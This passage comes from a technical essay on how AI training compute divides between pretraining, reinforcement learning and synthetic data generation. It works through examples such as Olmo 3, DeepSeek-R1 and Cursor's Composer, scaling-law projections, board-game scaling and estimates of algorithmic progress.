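| All | 8N | 25% |
| Half | 10N | 40% |
| A quarter | 14N | 57% |
| A tenth | 26N | 77% |

Generation takes more compute than training once a developer discards over two thirds of the generated tokens. The formula leaves out the extra attention compute that long texts need and the compute used by any model that judges the attempts. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, counts the judging model's compute separately and points out that a larger model allows fewer attempts or updates on the same budget.

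### A worked example

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think trained on about 18.7 billion tokens during reinforcement learning, according to Morrison and colleagues. If it kept everything it wrote, the compute was:

Generation: 2 × 32 billion × 18.7 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

Training: 6 × 32 billion × 18.7 billion ≈ 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP

Reinforcement learning took a total of 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Pretraining on about 6 trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10^24, so reinforcement learning accounts for 0.4 per cent of the two stages' combined compute. Even if three quarters of the generated tokens were discarded before training, the share would be 0.7 per cent.

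Measured in GPU-hours, the share is about twenty times as large. The stages specific to the Think model, mostly reinforcement learning, took 97,000 GPU-hours, or 8 per cent of the total, compared with 1.12 million for the base model. Generating text is slow because a model has to write its tokens one after another, whereas chips can process many tokens of existing text at once. Olmo 3's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Generating them took about eight times as long as the corresponding training step, and the chips assigned to training were idle for about three quarters of the time.

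By this count of operations, the chips ran at about 1.4 per cent of their top speed in the Think stages and about 29 per cent while training the base model. A developer's stated share of compute for reinforcement learning is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also says whether it measures operations or chip time.

### Growth since 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known reasoning model (one that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers). Until about then, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

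OpenAI claims a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute from o1 to its successor o3, and xAI claims a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4, according to Khatri and colleagues. Neither claim includes reinforcement learning's share of total compute, which could still be small after a tenfold increase from a very low base.

DeepSeek disclosed much more about R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company first trained R1-Zero, an experimental version, on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, then trained R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours. Preparing examples for fine-tuning took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, which at $2 an hour matches the $294,000 reported in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. That figure excludes about $6 million spent on the base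 model and appears to exclude DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model.

Khatri and colleagues estimate that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pretraining. R1's own 41,000 GPU-hours were about 1.5 per cent of the pretraining total. Both percentages compare GPU-hours, so the shares of operations were probably lower.

Increasing reinforcement learning compute has little effect on total training compute while it is small relative to pretraining. If it starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9 per cent. If it already equals pretraining compute, a tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight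 months. To continue at that rate afterwards, the total compute budget would have to grow almost as fast.

The low base also helps explain how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 with probably less training compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training with these methods matches the performance from spending $200 million and $2 million without them. The saving varies between benchmarks, and Epoch AI had little data to estimate it. OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more good training problems, and OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release a model soon.

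### The share in 2026

The largest published shares come from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor claims that it scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold for its coding model Composer 1.5, and that the model's post-training used more compute than the pretraining of its base model. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it claims that 85 per cent of the compute for a later model, built on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, went into additional training and reinforcement learning.

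These claims show that post-training can use more compute than pretraining, but they are weak evidence of the usual share at the frontier. Cursor started from a model that another company had pretrained, so it had good reason to spend its own money on the later stages. The 85 per cent also includes training other than reinforcement learning, and Cursor doesn't specify a unit. If it measured GPU-hours, and the later stages ran at a fifth of the utilisation of pretraining, they would account for about 53 per cent of the operations.

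Olmo 3 is much better documented, but it is a research model and far smaller than frontier models. Reinforcement learning took 17 per cent of its GPU-hours when experiments are included, and 8 per cent for the final run of the 32-billion-parameter Think model. The leading developers of closed models have published no comparable breakdown, so the share in their runs could be anywhere from a few per cent to more than half.

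### How performance rises with compute

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to measure what additional reinforcement learning achieves. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 problems from the same collection and measured the average success rate on them after every 100 updates. This rate followed a curve that rises slowly, speeds up and then levels off:

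R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, C is the compute used, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the success rate rises.

Their preferred recipe had a B of about 2. At that value, a model achieves 20 per cent of its possible gain at half of C_mid, 50 per cent at C_mid, 80 per cent at twice C_mid and 99 per cent at ten times C_mid. A laboratory already far beyond C_mid therefore gains little from more compute unless it also raises the ceiling.

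Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and extended it to 100,000, and it closely matched the later results. In three repeats of a smaller run, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02.

The performance ceiling depended on both the model and the training method. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model, and outperformed it with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Larger batches and longer attempts also raised the ceiling, although both slowed progress at first. Changing the formula that turns rewards into weight updates also helped. Using more precise numbers in the final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because small rounding differences between the software that generated text and the software that trained the model had distorted the updates.

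These improvements seem to overlap, so the effect of any one of them depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling hardly moved, and training mainly became less efficient. They measured performance on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, and success on those doesn't guarantee similar progress on other kinds.

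More pretraining also makes reinforcement learning more productive. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on records of human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, and models pretrained on more games gained more from each increase. These results are compatible with the levelling-off curve because most of the runs were too short to reach its flat part.

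From these results, Shen and colleagues calculated that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget, from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 per cent for one with 680 million. A theoretical study, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), found instead that the best share rises and then falls, with pretraining always receiving the most compute. Neither result can safely be applied to the largest runs, because the chess calculation stops at 10^21 FLOP, about a 500,000th of the compute estimated for Grok 4, and the theoretical study analyses a highly simplified network.

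Running a finished model for longer on each question may improve its answers more efficiently than further training. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimated from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute typically brings the same gain as a 100-fold increase in the compute used to answer. He concluded that such increases in training would soon become impractical. Epoch AI replied that extra answering time is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve, but argued that the data are limited and that training methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. It also argued that reinforcement learning can enable models to do tasks that no amount of extra answering time would make possible.

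### New abilities or existing ones

Whether that last claim is true remains in dispute. Researchers often test it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent, and training raises the first rate to 90 per cent but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11 to 45 per cent. With 100 attempts at each problem, however, the average chance of solving it at least once falls from 93 per cent to 50 per cent.

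Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models in 2025. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, according to *Slowdown After 2028*. Changing the training method barely moved the crossing point, and longer training made it come slightly earlier. If reinforcement learning had taught the models to solve problems they couldn't solve before, longer training should have delayed or prevented the crossing.

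The main evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model new methods comes from longer training. In the ProRL experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 updates on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model learned ways of solving problems that its base model didn't have. The run took 16,000 GPU-hours and needed special measures to keep training stable. The runs in the Yue experiment lasted only 150 to 450 updates, so they may have stopped too early for new methods to appear.

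Shen and colleagues found evidence for both views in their chess study, where they could examine the probability of every legal move instead of only the final answers. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three. But it also raised the probability of wrong moves, which helps explain why the larger models' chance of success in 16 attempts hardly improved.

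A move with a probability of just under 5 per cent isn't strictly new, since it would almost certainly appear in 100 attempts. But a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row would take about 8,000 attempts on average. On long tasks, making rare steps common can therefore give a model an ability that it lacked in practice, even if no single step is new.

### Synthetic pretraining data

Models also write text for pretraining, partly because human text is limited. Developers report widely varying shares. Microsoft reports that the training mixture for Phi-4 (2024) was about 40 per cent synthetic text and another 15 per cent web pages rewritten by a model. The American company Arcee generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large (2025), which was trained on 17 trillion. Meta reports using no text from other language models to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B.

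Writing a synthetic token takes 2N_w FLOP, where N_w is the number of active parameters of the model that writes it. Training a model with N active parameters on that token takes 6N. The ratio between them is

N_w / (3N)

Generating text takes as much compute as training on it once if the generating model is three times as large as the model being trained. A small generating model takes much less. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano, which has about 3.5 billion active parameters, partly on 2.1 trillion new tokens that a model with 3 billion active parameters produced by rephrasing web pages. Generating these tokens took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the formula, or 2.4 per cent of the compute for training Nemotron on 25 trillion tokens. Processing the original pages may have doubled the compute used for generation.

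Data for later stages of training can take more compute to produce than pretraining data, even when there is less of it. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute used 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate fine-tuning examples and filter problems for reinforcement learning. These GPUs were slower than the ones used for training, so the hours aren't comparable with training hours. The work emitted an estimated 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Morrison and colleagues estimate that all of Olmo 3's final training runs together emitted 647 tonnes.

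A developer can reuse generated training data for several models, just as it can reuse a design from an architecture search, so it is debatable how much of the generation compute belongs to any one model. Epoch AI also asks whether the total should include the compute used to train the model that generated the data. Adding all of that compute to every model trained on the data would count the same training run many times.

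### Training length or a fourth category

One way to fit generation into the earlier division is to convert it into training length. Since writing a token takes a third as much compute as training on it, three generated tokens would count as one additional training token. The alternative is to add a fourth factor, G:

total compute = E × D × H × G

For a single run, H is 1, and G is the run's total compute divided by the compute for its weight updates. G was about 230 for AlphaGo Zero but barely above 1 for Olmo 3 Think. AlphaGo Zero evaluated 1,600 positions to choose each move, whereas a language model chooses each token with a single forward pass.

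Composer 2.5 is a more extreme example than Olmo 3, if Cursor's 85 per cent refers to operations. Its base model has about 33 billion active parameters and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. If the 85 per cent does refer to operations, the total would be about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 127 times GPT-3's. The table divides that growth in four ways, with rounded log shares. The two middle rows treat all of the later training as reinforcement learning.

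| Treatment of generation | Compute per token | Training length | Fourth category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of training length | −35% | 135% | – |
| Separate, nothing discarded | −35% | 130% | 5% |
| Separate, three quarters discarded | −35% | 121% | 14% |
| All later training separate | −35% | 95% | 39% |

The last row moves weight updates as well as generation into the fourth category. This is useful for comparing pretraining with everything after it, but it no longer measures the compute used to produce data. Counting only generation separately is better for that purpose, because generated text that a model never trains on doesn't lengthen its training in any useful sense. However, developers would have to disclose how much generated text they discard, and they seldom do.

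How reinforcement learning compute is classified matters less over longer periods. If half of Grok 4's estimated compute went to reinforcement learning, a separate category for that half would account for 9 per cent of the growth since GPT-3 and 3 per cent of the growth since AlexNet.

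## What the division implies for human-level performance in specific domains

The gain from ten times as much compute depends on how a laboratory uses it, because larger models, more data, extra trials and reinforcement learning have different returns and limits. Anyone forecasting when a system will match people at some task therefore needs to know how developers will divide their compute, as well as how much they will have.

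Meta's Llama 3.1 models show the effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared training compute with ability in two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. It measured ability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half of the time.

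On logarithmic scales, a straight line accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in time horizon within the families, but the largest models fell slightly below the line. Meta had trained the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, so all the extra compute went into model size. Whitfill and colleagues then replaced each model's compute with the amount a balanced run would need to reach the same loss, according to Chinchilla's formula. The line then accounted for 95 per cent of the variation.

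### How quickly error falls with compute

In many domains, error falls as a power of compute C:

error ∝ C^−γ

Halving the error therefore takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute. If γ is 0.3, that is about 10 times as much. If γ is 0.05, it is 2^20, or about a million times.

The time it takes to reach human level also depends on how far the best systems are from it at the start. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that systems took 15 years to match people on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), 7 years on ImageNet, and 9 months on GLUE (a set of language tests).

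In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017) measured how error changed with the amount of training data in several domains. They trained models on random subsets of a dataset, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the best model at each size. The work took about 50 years of GPU time. Error fell as a power of the amount of data in every domain, with exponents from 0.07 to 0.35. Better model designs lowered the error but did not change the exponent.

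More data kept helping only if the model grew too. In translation, the error of fixed-size models fell quickly at first and then levelled off. When the researchers chose a larger model for each larger dataset, the error kept falling, though with a power-law exponent of only 0.13.

### Projections for images, speech and language

Two years later, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, used these curves to project how much data and how large a model it would take to reach targets set by experts. For image classification, the target was to cut the share of wrong answers from 19.4 to 5 per cent. With a data exponent of 0.309, that requires

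(19.4 / 5)^(1/0.309) ≈ 80 times as many images

According to the paper, the number of training images must increase 81-fold. Model size grows as the 0.57th power of the number of images, so the model must be about 12 times as large. Compute per image is roughly proportional to model size, so total compute rises about 1,000-fold.

The table gives all five projections. The growth in compute is the growth in data multiplied by the growth in model size, and the last column is calculated from the published exponents.

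| Domain | Error at the time | Target | Data | Model size | Compute | Compute to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 9.5% of characters | 4% | 33x | 6.6x | 220x | 39x |
| Image classification | 19.4% of images | 5% | 81x | 12x | 1,000x | 34x |
| Translation | 28% of word pieces | 12% | 750x | 90x | 68,000x | 9,000x |
| Predicting words | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | 100x | 23x | 2,300x | 46 million x |
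| Predicting characters | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | 971x | 456x | 440,000x | 1.5 million x |

Nats and bits are units of loss. The language targets are close to estimates of how unpredictable English is even to a perfect reader, so halving the language losses may be impossible with any amount of compute. The speech projection of 33 times as much data doesn't quite fit its own curve, which gives about 19 times.

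Data accounts for 53 to 65 per cent of the projected growth in compute, calculated from the exponents in log terms. This is closer to Chinchilla's even division than to the 27 per cent that Kaplan and colleagues recommended a year later. But the Baidu researchers looked for the best model for each amount of data, not the best use of a compute budget.

The target for predicting characters is the easiest to check. The projected requirements were a model with 146 billion parameters and 3.4 trillion characters of text. One pass over that text would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss in 2022 was about 1.98 nats per token, or 2.85 bits. If a token holds roughly four characters, that is 0.71 bits per character, almost exactly the target. Chinchilla used a fifth of the projected compute, with about half the parameters and more text. The comparison is rough because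 the two figures are for different collections of text, but the projection seems to have been too pessimistic. The projection assumed a recurrent network, which reads text one step at a time, whereas Chinchilla was a Transformer.

For images, the projection was far too optimistic. OpenAI's count for ResNet, the kind of network that Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos started from, was about 10^19 FLOP. By 2020 the best error was 11.5 per cent, which the projection implied would take about 14 times as much compute as an error of 19.4 per cent. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, estimated that it took around 10^23 FLOP, 10,000 times the count for ResNet. Their estimate is based on the chips' rated speed, so the true increase may have been nearer 3,000-fold. A likely reason for the gap is that the projection assumed a plentiful supply of new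 labelled photographs. Without them, laboratories had to rely on larger networks and other, less productive uses of compute.

Speech recognition should have needed little compute, about 10^20 FLOP for one pass over the data. The harder requirement was probably the data, about 55 terabytes of transcribed recordings.

### Compute and error in published models

Thompson and colleagues collected results from 1,058 papers and examined how much compute had accompanied each improvement, whereas the Baidu researchers trained models themselves.

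Theory suggests that halving the error takes at least 16 times as much compute. Statistical error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times as many. If the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the data, compute per example also rises at least fourfold.

Models with half the error on ImageNet used about 2^9, or 500, times as much compute per image. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9, or from 130 to 15,000 times as much compute. When Thompson and colleagues estimated total training compute from the hardware, the exponent rose to about 14, or 16,000 times as much compute for half the error. Comparing the two exponents suggests that compute per image accounted for roughly two thirds of the growth in log terms, though the estimates come from different sets of papers.

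For object detection, translation and the recognition of names in text, the exponents were around 50. Halving the error would take 10^15 times as much compute, which is hard to take literally. The high exponents may just mean that researchers in those areas used very different amounts of compute to get similar results.

Projections of the trends to lower error rates depend heavily on the equation used. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well as a power law, but the two gave very different projections for ImageNet.

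| ImageNet error | Compute by the power law (FLOP) | Compute by the exponential curve (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (2020) | 10^23 | 10^23 |
| 5% | 10^28 | 10^36 |
| 1% | 10^37 | 10^129 |

Thompson and colleagues concluded that deep learning could not reach such targets without much more efficient methods. The lower compute figure for 5 per cent error is now only about 20 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, but nobody has a reason to use that much to classify photographs. By 2022, Google's ViT-e had cut the error to about 9 per cent, according to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). By the power law, that reduction alone would take about 25 times as much compute. Some of the remaining error may come from ambiguous or wrongly labelled pictures, which more compute can't correct.

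For SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, the power law gives 10^24 FLOP for an error rate of 2 per cent and 10^27 for 1 per cent. Developers have since trained several language models with more than 10^24 FLOP, but for a wide variety of tasks, so their results can't test a projection for models built to answer such questions.

### Board games

Board games give the best evidence that more compute can be enough without a change in method. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught successor to AlphaGo Zero, to study Hex. In Hex, two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The game is useful here because changing the size of the board makes it easier or harder without changing the rules.

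Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, varying their depth, width and length of training. He saved 2,800 versions during training and had them play each other about 700 million times. He used the results to calculate Elo ratings, which predict a player's chance of winning from the difference between its rating and its opponent's. He set perfect play at zero, using MoHex, a program that can play perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9.

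Between random play and perfect play, the best rating for a given amount of compute followed

Elo ≈ 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × b − 4,400

where b is the width of the board. Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 500 points, and a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. Each extra row makes the game 430 points harder, so perfect play needs 10^(430/510), or about 7, times as much compute.

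The formula gives about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, a thirtieth of AlexNet's training compute, for perfect play on a 9 × 9 board. For a 19 × 19 board, the size used in Go, it gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 30 times what AlphaGo Zero used. The 19 × 19 figure is speculative because that board is more than twice as wide as any that Jones tested, though within his range, results from small boards predicted results from larger ones well. Matching people takes much less than perfect play. A program called Polygames surpassed human players on large boards in 2020.

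Neumann and Gros later found similar curves in the games Connect Four and Pentago, in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022). An Elo rating is proportional to the logarithm of playing strength, so a rating that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute means that strength grows as a power of compute, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out. Neumann and Gros also showed that the best network size grows as a power of compute, so even in a game with simple rules and unlimited practice, a developer has to divide compute sensibly between a larger network and more games.

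### How much of the progress came from better methods

Outside such games, compute has rarely grown while methods stayed the same. Hernandez and Brown measured how much better methods had reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They trained newer image networks until the right label was among the top five guesses for 79.1 per cent of the images. By 2019, EfficientNet-B0 could reach that level with 44 times less compute than AlexNet. A forecaster in 2012 who assumed that methods would not improve would have overestimated the compute needed by that factor.

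The saving can be divided the same way as the growth. The first two columns of figures come from Hernandez and Brown, and the log shares are calculated from them.

| Network | Reduction in examples processed | Reduction in compute per example | Total saving | Log share of fewer examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11x | 0.38x | 4.3x | about 165% |
| MobileNet (2017) | 8.2x | 1.35x | 11x | 88% |
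| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5x | 5.5x | 25x | 47% |
| EfficientNet-B0 (2019) | 22x | 2.0x | 44x | 82% |

EfficientNet-B0 reached AlexNet's accuracy after four passes through the training photographs, compared with AlexNet's 90. AlexNet had come within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 passes. If its training had stopped there, EfficientNet-B0's saving in compute would have been 30-fold.

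EfficientNet's design came partly from an automated search, and Hernandez and Brown's figure doesn't include the compute used for that search. The similar search for MnasNet took far more compute than training AlexNet, so EfficientNet may save compute overall only if people reuse its design.

In other respects, 44-fold is probably an underestimate. VGG needed more compute than AlexNet to reach any given accuracy, but it eventually reached a higher one. In a comparison at AlexNet's level, such a network looks like a step backwards. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the estimate depends heavily on the accuracy chosen. In their model, the compute needed for 60 per cent accuracy on the first guess halved every 7.7 months, while for 88 per cent it halved about every three weeks. Older designs could hardly reach 88 per cent with any amount of compute, so nearly all the progress towards it counts as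 better methods.

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided a fixed threshold by fitting one equation that relates the accuracy of 124 image models to their compute, data and year of publication. Dividing a gain in accuracy is harder than dividing a product, because the effect of a better method depends on how much compute is used with it. They therefore calculated the effect of changing the year, compute and data in each of the six possible orders, and averaged the results.

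| From | To | Better methods | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |

Methods contributed more in the early years, while compute and data became more important later. The overall estimate is that better methods halved the compute needed every nine months, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 4 to 25 months.

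Estimates for language models are larger and equally disputed. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods reduced the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by removing improvements from a small modern Transformer one at a time. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute each. The separate savings, including the step from older networks, multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together saved only 7.9-fold.

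The main exception was the Transformer itself. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before 2017, and found that its advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If one method's error falls as C^−γ₁ and a better method's as C^−γ₂, the saving from switching at compute C is

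saving ∝ C^(1 − γ₁/γ₂)

The saving is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, as the Baidu researchers had found for earlier designs, but it grows with compute if the new method has the higher exponent. With exponents of 0.04 and 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute makes the saving 1.6 times as large.

Extrapolating these results to the compute of 2023 gives a total saving of 3,360-fold, of which the switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Gundlach and colleagues measured only models with up to 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers many orders of magnitude. If it is roughly right, much of what looks like progress in methods would not have happened without more compute, and a laboratory with 2012's budget would have gained far less from the same ideas.

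The 3,360-fold total also includes a factor of 3.7, or 16 per cent of the gain in log terms, from replacing Kaplan and colleagues' rule for balancing model size and data with Chinchilla's. The change counts as a better method because it lowers the loss without adding compute. Much of the growth in training length after GPT-3 was therefore also an improvement in method, and a forecast that counts it as both extra data and better algorithms would be too high.

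The factor of 3.7 is calculated as if developers had followed the earlier rule exactly, but they hadn't. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, GPT-3 used about 1.6 times as much compute as a balanced run would have needed to reach the same loss, and Gopher used twice as much. Whatever the true size of this gain, developers can make it only once.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate from their data that ten times as much training compute, with the same methods, makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. But laboratories have also used growing compute for experiments, which produce better methods. With those improvements included, their model implies that the time horizon becomes about 7.7 times as long for each tenfold increase in compute. On a log scale, larger training runs by themselves account for only about half of that gain.

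### Domains with and without automatic checking

Compute can replace human data most easily where a program can judge the result. In Go and Hex, the rules determine who has won, so a program can create as many training games as it has time to play. In mathematics and programming, known answers and software tests provide the same kind of check for reinforcement learning, though there are limits on suitable problems and on what the training can teach.

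Labelled photographs, transcripts and translations have no such check. A model can produce a million translations, but it isn't much better at judging them than at translating. People would therefore have had to supply most of the projected 750-fold increase in translated text, unless a method could learn from other kinds of text instead. Large language models do this by training on ordinary writing, which nobody has to label. Their predictions can also be checked automatically, since the next word is already in the text. But this check shows only whether the model predicted what people wrote, not whether an argument is sound or advice is good.

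A reliable check also makes it useful to spend compute while answering, because a program can generate many solutions and keep one that passes. Jones's Hex player had no such check on its final moves, but it could still make up for less training by searching more positions before each move. A tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15-fold increase in compute during play. Where nobody can check the answers, a system has to guess which of its attempts is best, so additional attempts help less.

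Recent progress on software tasks has been fast. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and that of the later Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. In May 2026, METR reported at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and said that longer estimates are unreliable with its current tasks. Since Anthropic hasn't published the training compute of these models, outsiders can't say how much larger runs, reinforcement learning and better methods each contributed to the gain.

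These figures also don't carry over to work that is hard to check. A programmer can often test in seconds whether a change works, while a teacher may wait years to find out whether a course helped. More compute may still help in teaching, through better general models, but developers have fewer ways to use it to produce suitable training data.

### Garfinkel's argument and the record since 2018

Many people took OpenAI's 2018 finding as a reason to expect very capable systems soon. In the post *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (revised February 2019), Garfinkel argued that it could just as easily be a reason not to expect them soon. People could already see how much AI had improved, so if the compute behind that improvement had grown faster than they thought, each increase in compute must have achieved less than they thought.

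If compute had doubled every two years, it would have risen less than sixfold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, or about 0.75 orders of magnitude. It actually rose by about 5.5 orders of magnitude. An observer who assumed the slower trend would therefore have overestimated the progress made per order of magnitude by a factor of about seven.

Garfinkel added that such rapid growth couldn't last, so progress would probably soon slow and disappoint people. He said this would hold only if compute was one of the main causes of progress and nothing else changed very much. He also noted that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects, which would matter less if progress depended on what a typical researcher could afford.

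In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including earlier experiments. At the growth rate OpenAI reported, the cost of a single experiment would reach the limit for a private company, $20 billion, in about four years, and the limit for the American government, 1 per cent of national income, in five or six. Cheaper specialised chips might add another three or four years.

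Garfinkel and Carey were right about the growth of compute. At OpenAI's rate, the largest training run would have grown more than 100 million-fold between AlphaGo Zero and July 2025, but Grok 4 is estimated to have used only about 3,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The trend also ended long before it reached Carey's financial limit, since GPT-4.5's final run probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars rather than tens of billions.

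There is less evidence of the predicted slowdown in progress. On METR's software tasks, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a period that began just after Garfinkel's post. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's total research compute grew at nearly the same rate over a similar period. Each order of magnitude of compute therefore seems to have lengthened the time horizon by about the same factor.

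It may even have risen since then. METR's table of January 2026 shows the horizon doubling every 89 days from 2024 onwards, though METR later reduced some of the recent values by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, based on tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. At Epoch AI's headline growth rate for training compute, 4.4-fold a year, the returns compare as follows.

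| Doubling time of the horizon | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude gained per order of magnitude of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019–2025) | 3.3x | 0.8 |
| 4.2 months (UK AI Security Institute) | 7.2x | 1.3 |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 17x | 1.9 |

The last two rows are uncertain because the compute of the newest closed models is unknown. But for the return to have stayed at 0.8 with a doubling time of 4.2 months, compute would have had to grow about 12-fold a year, which is faster than even OpenAI's original trend.

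The way developers divide compute explains this better. Reinforcement learning used so little compute at first that even large proportional increases added little to the total. If those increases produced much of the recent gain, the return on total compute would look unusually high for a while, then fall once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the compute. Garfinkel's reasoning would apply again from that point, unless developers began scaling up another neglected use of compute.

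Whether returns have fallen also depends on the measure. For models trained on Chinchilla's data, the corrected formula predicts that the 120-fold increase in compute from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B would lower the loss from 2.01 to 1.90, about 6 per cent. Garfinkel was clearly right that large increases in compute bring small improvements in loss. But a slightly lower error rate at each step can let a model finish a much longer task, so steady small improvements in loss are compatible with rapid growth in the time horizon.

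Garfinkel considered one possible reply to his argument, that systems might become far more capable once compute passed some threshold, such as the amount a human brain uses. Carey had estimated such thresholds. The median estimate he used for simulating a brain is 10^18 operations a second, and running that for the first 18 years of a life takes

10^18 × 18 years × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds a year ≈ 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP

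This is very close to the estimate for Grok 4. Carey expected OpenAI's trend to reach that amount within three and a half years, but reaching it took about seven. It is also weak evidence of Grok 4's abilities. The estimates for simulating a brain differ by more than 11 orders of magnitude, and AlphaGo Zero had already passed the lowest of them. Carey also assumed that the system would learn as efficiently as a person and have similar data and built-in knowledge, none of which comes from compute alone.

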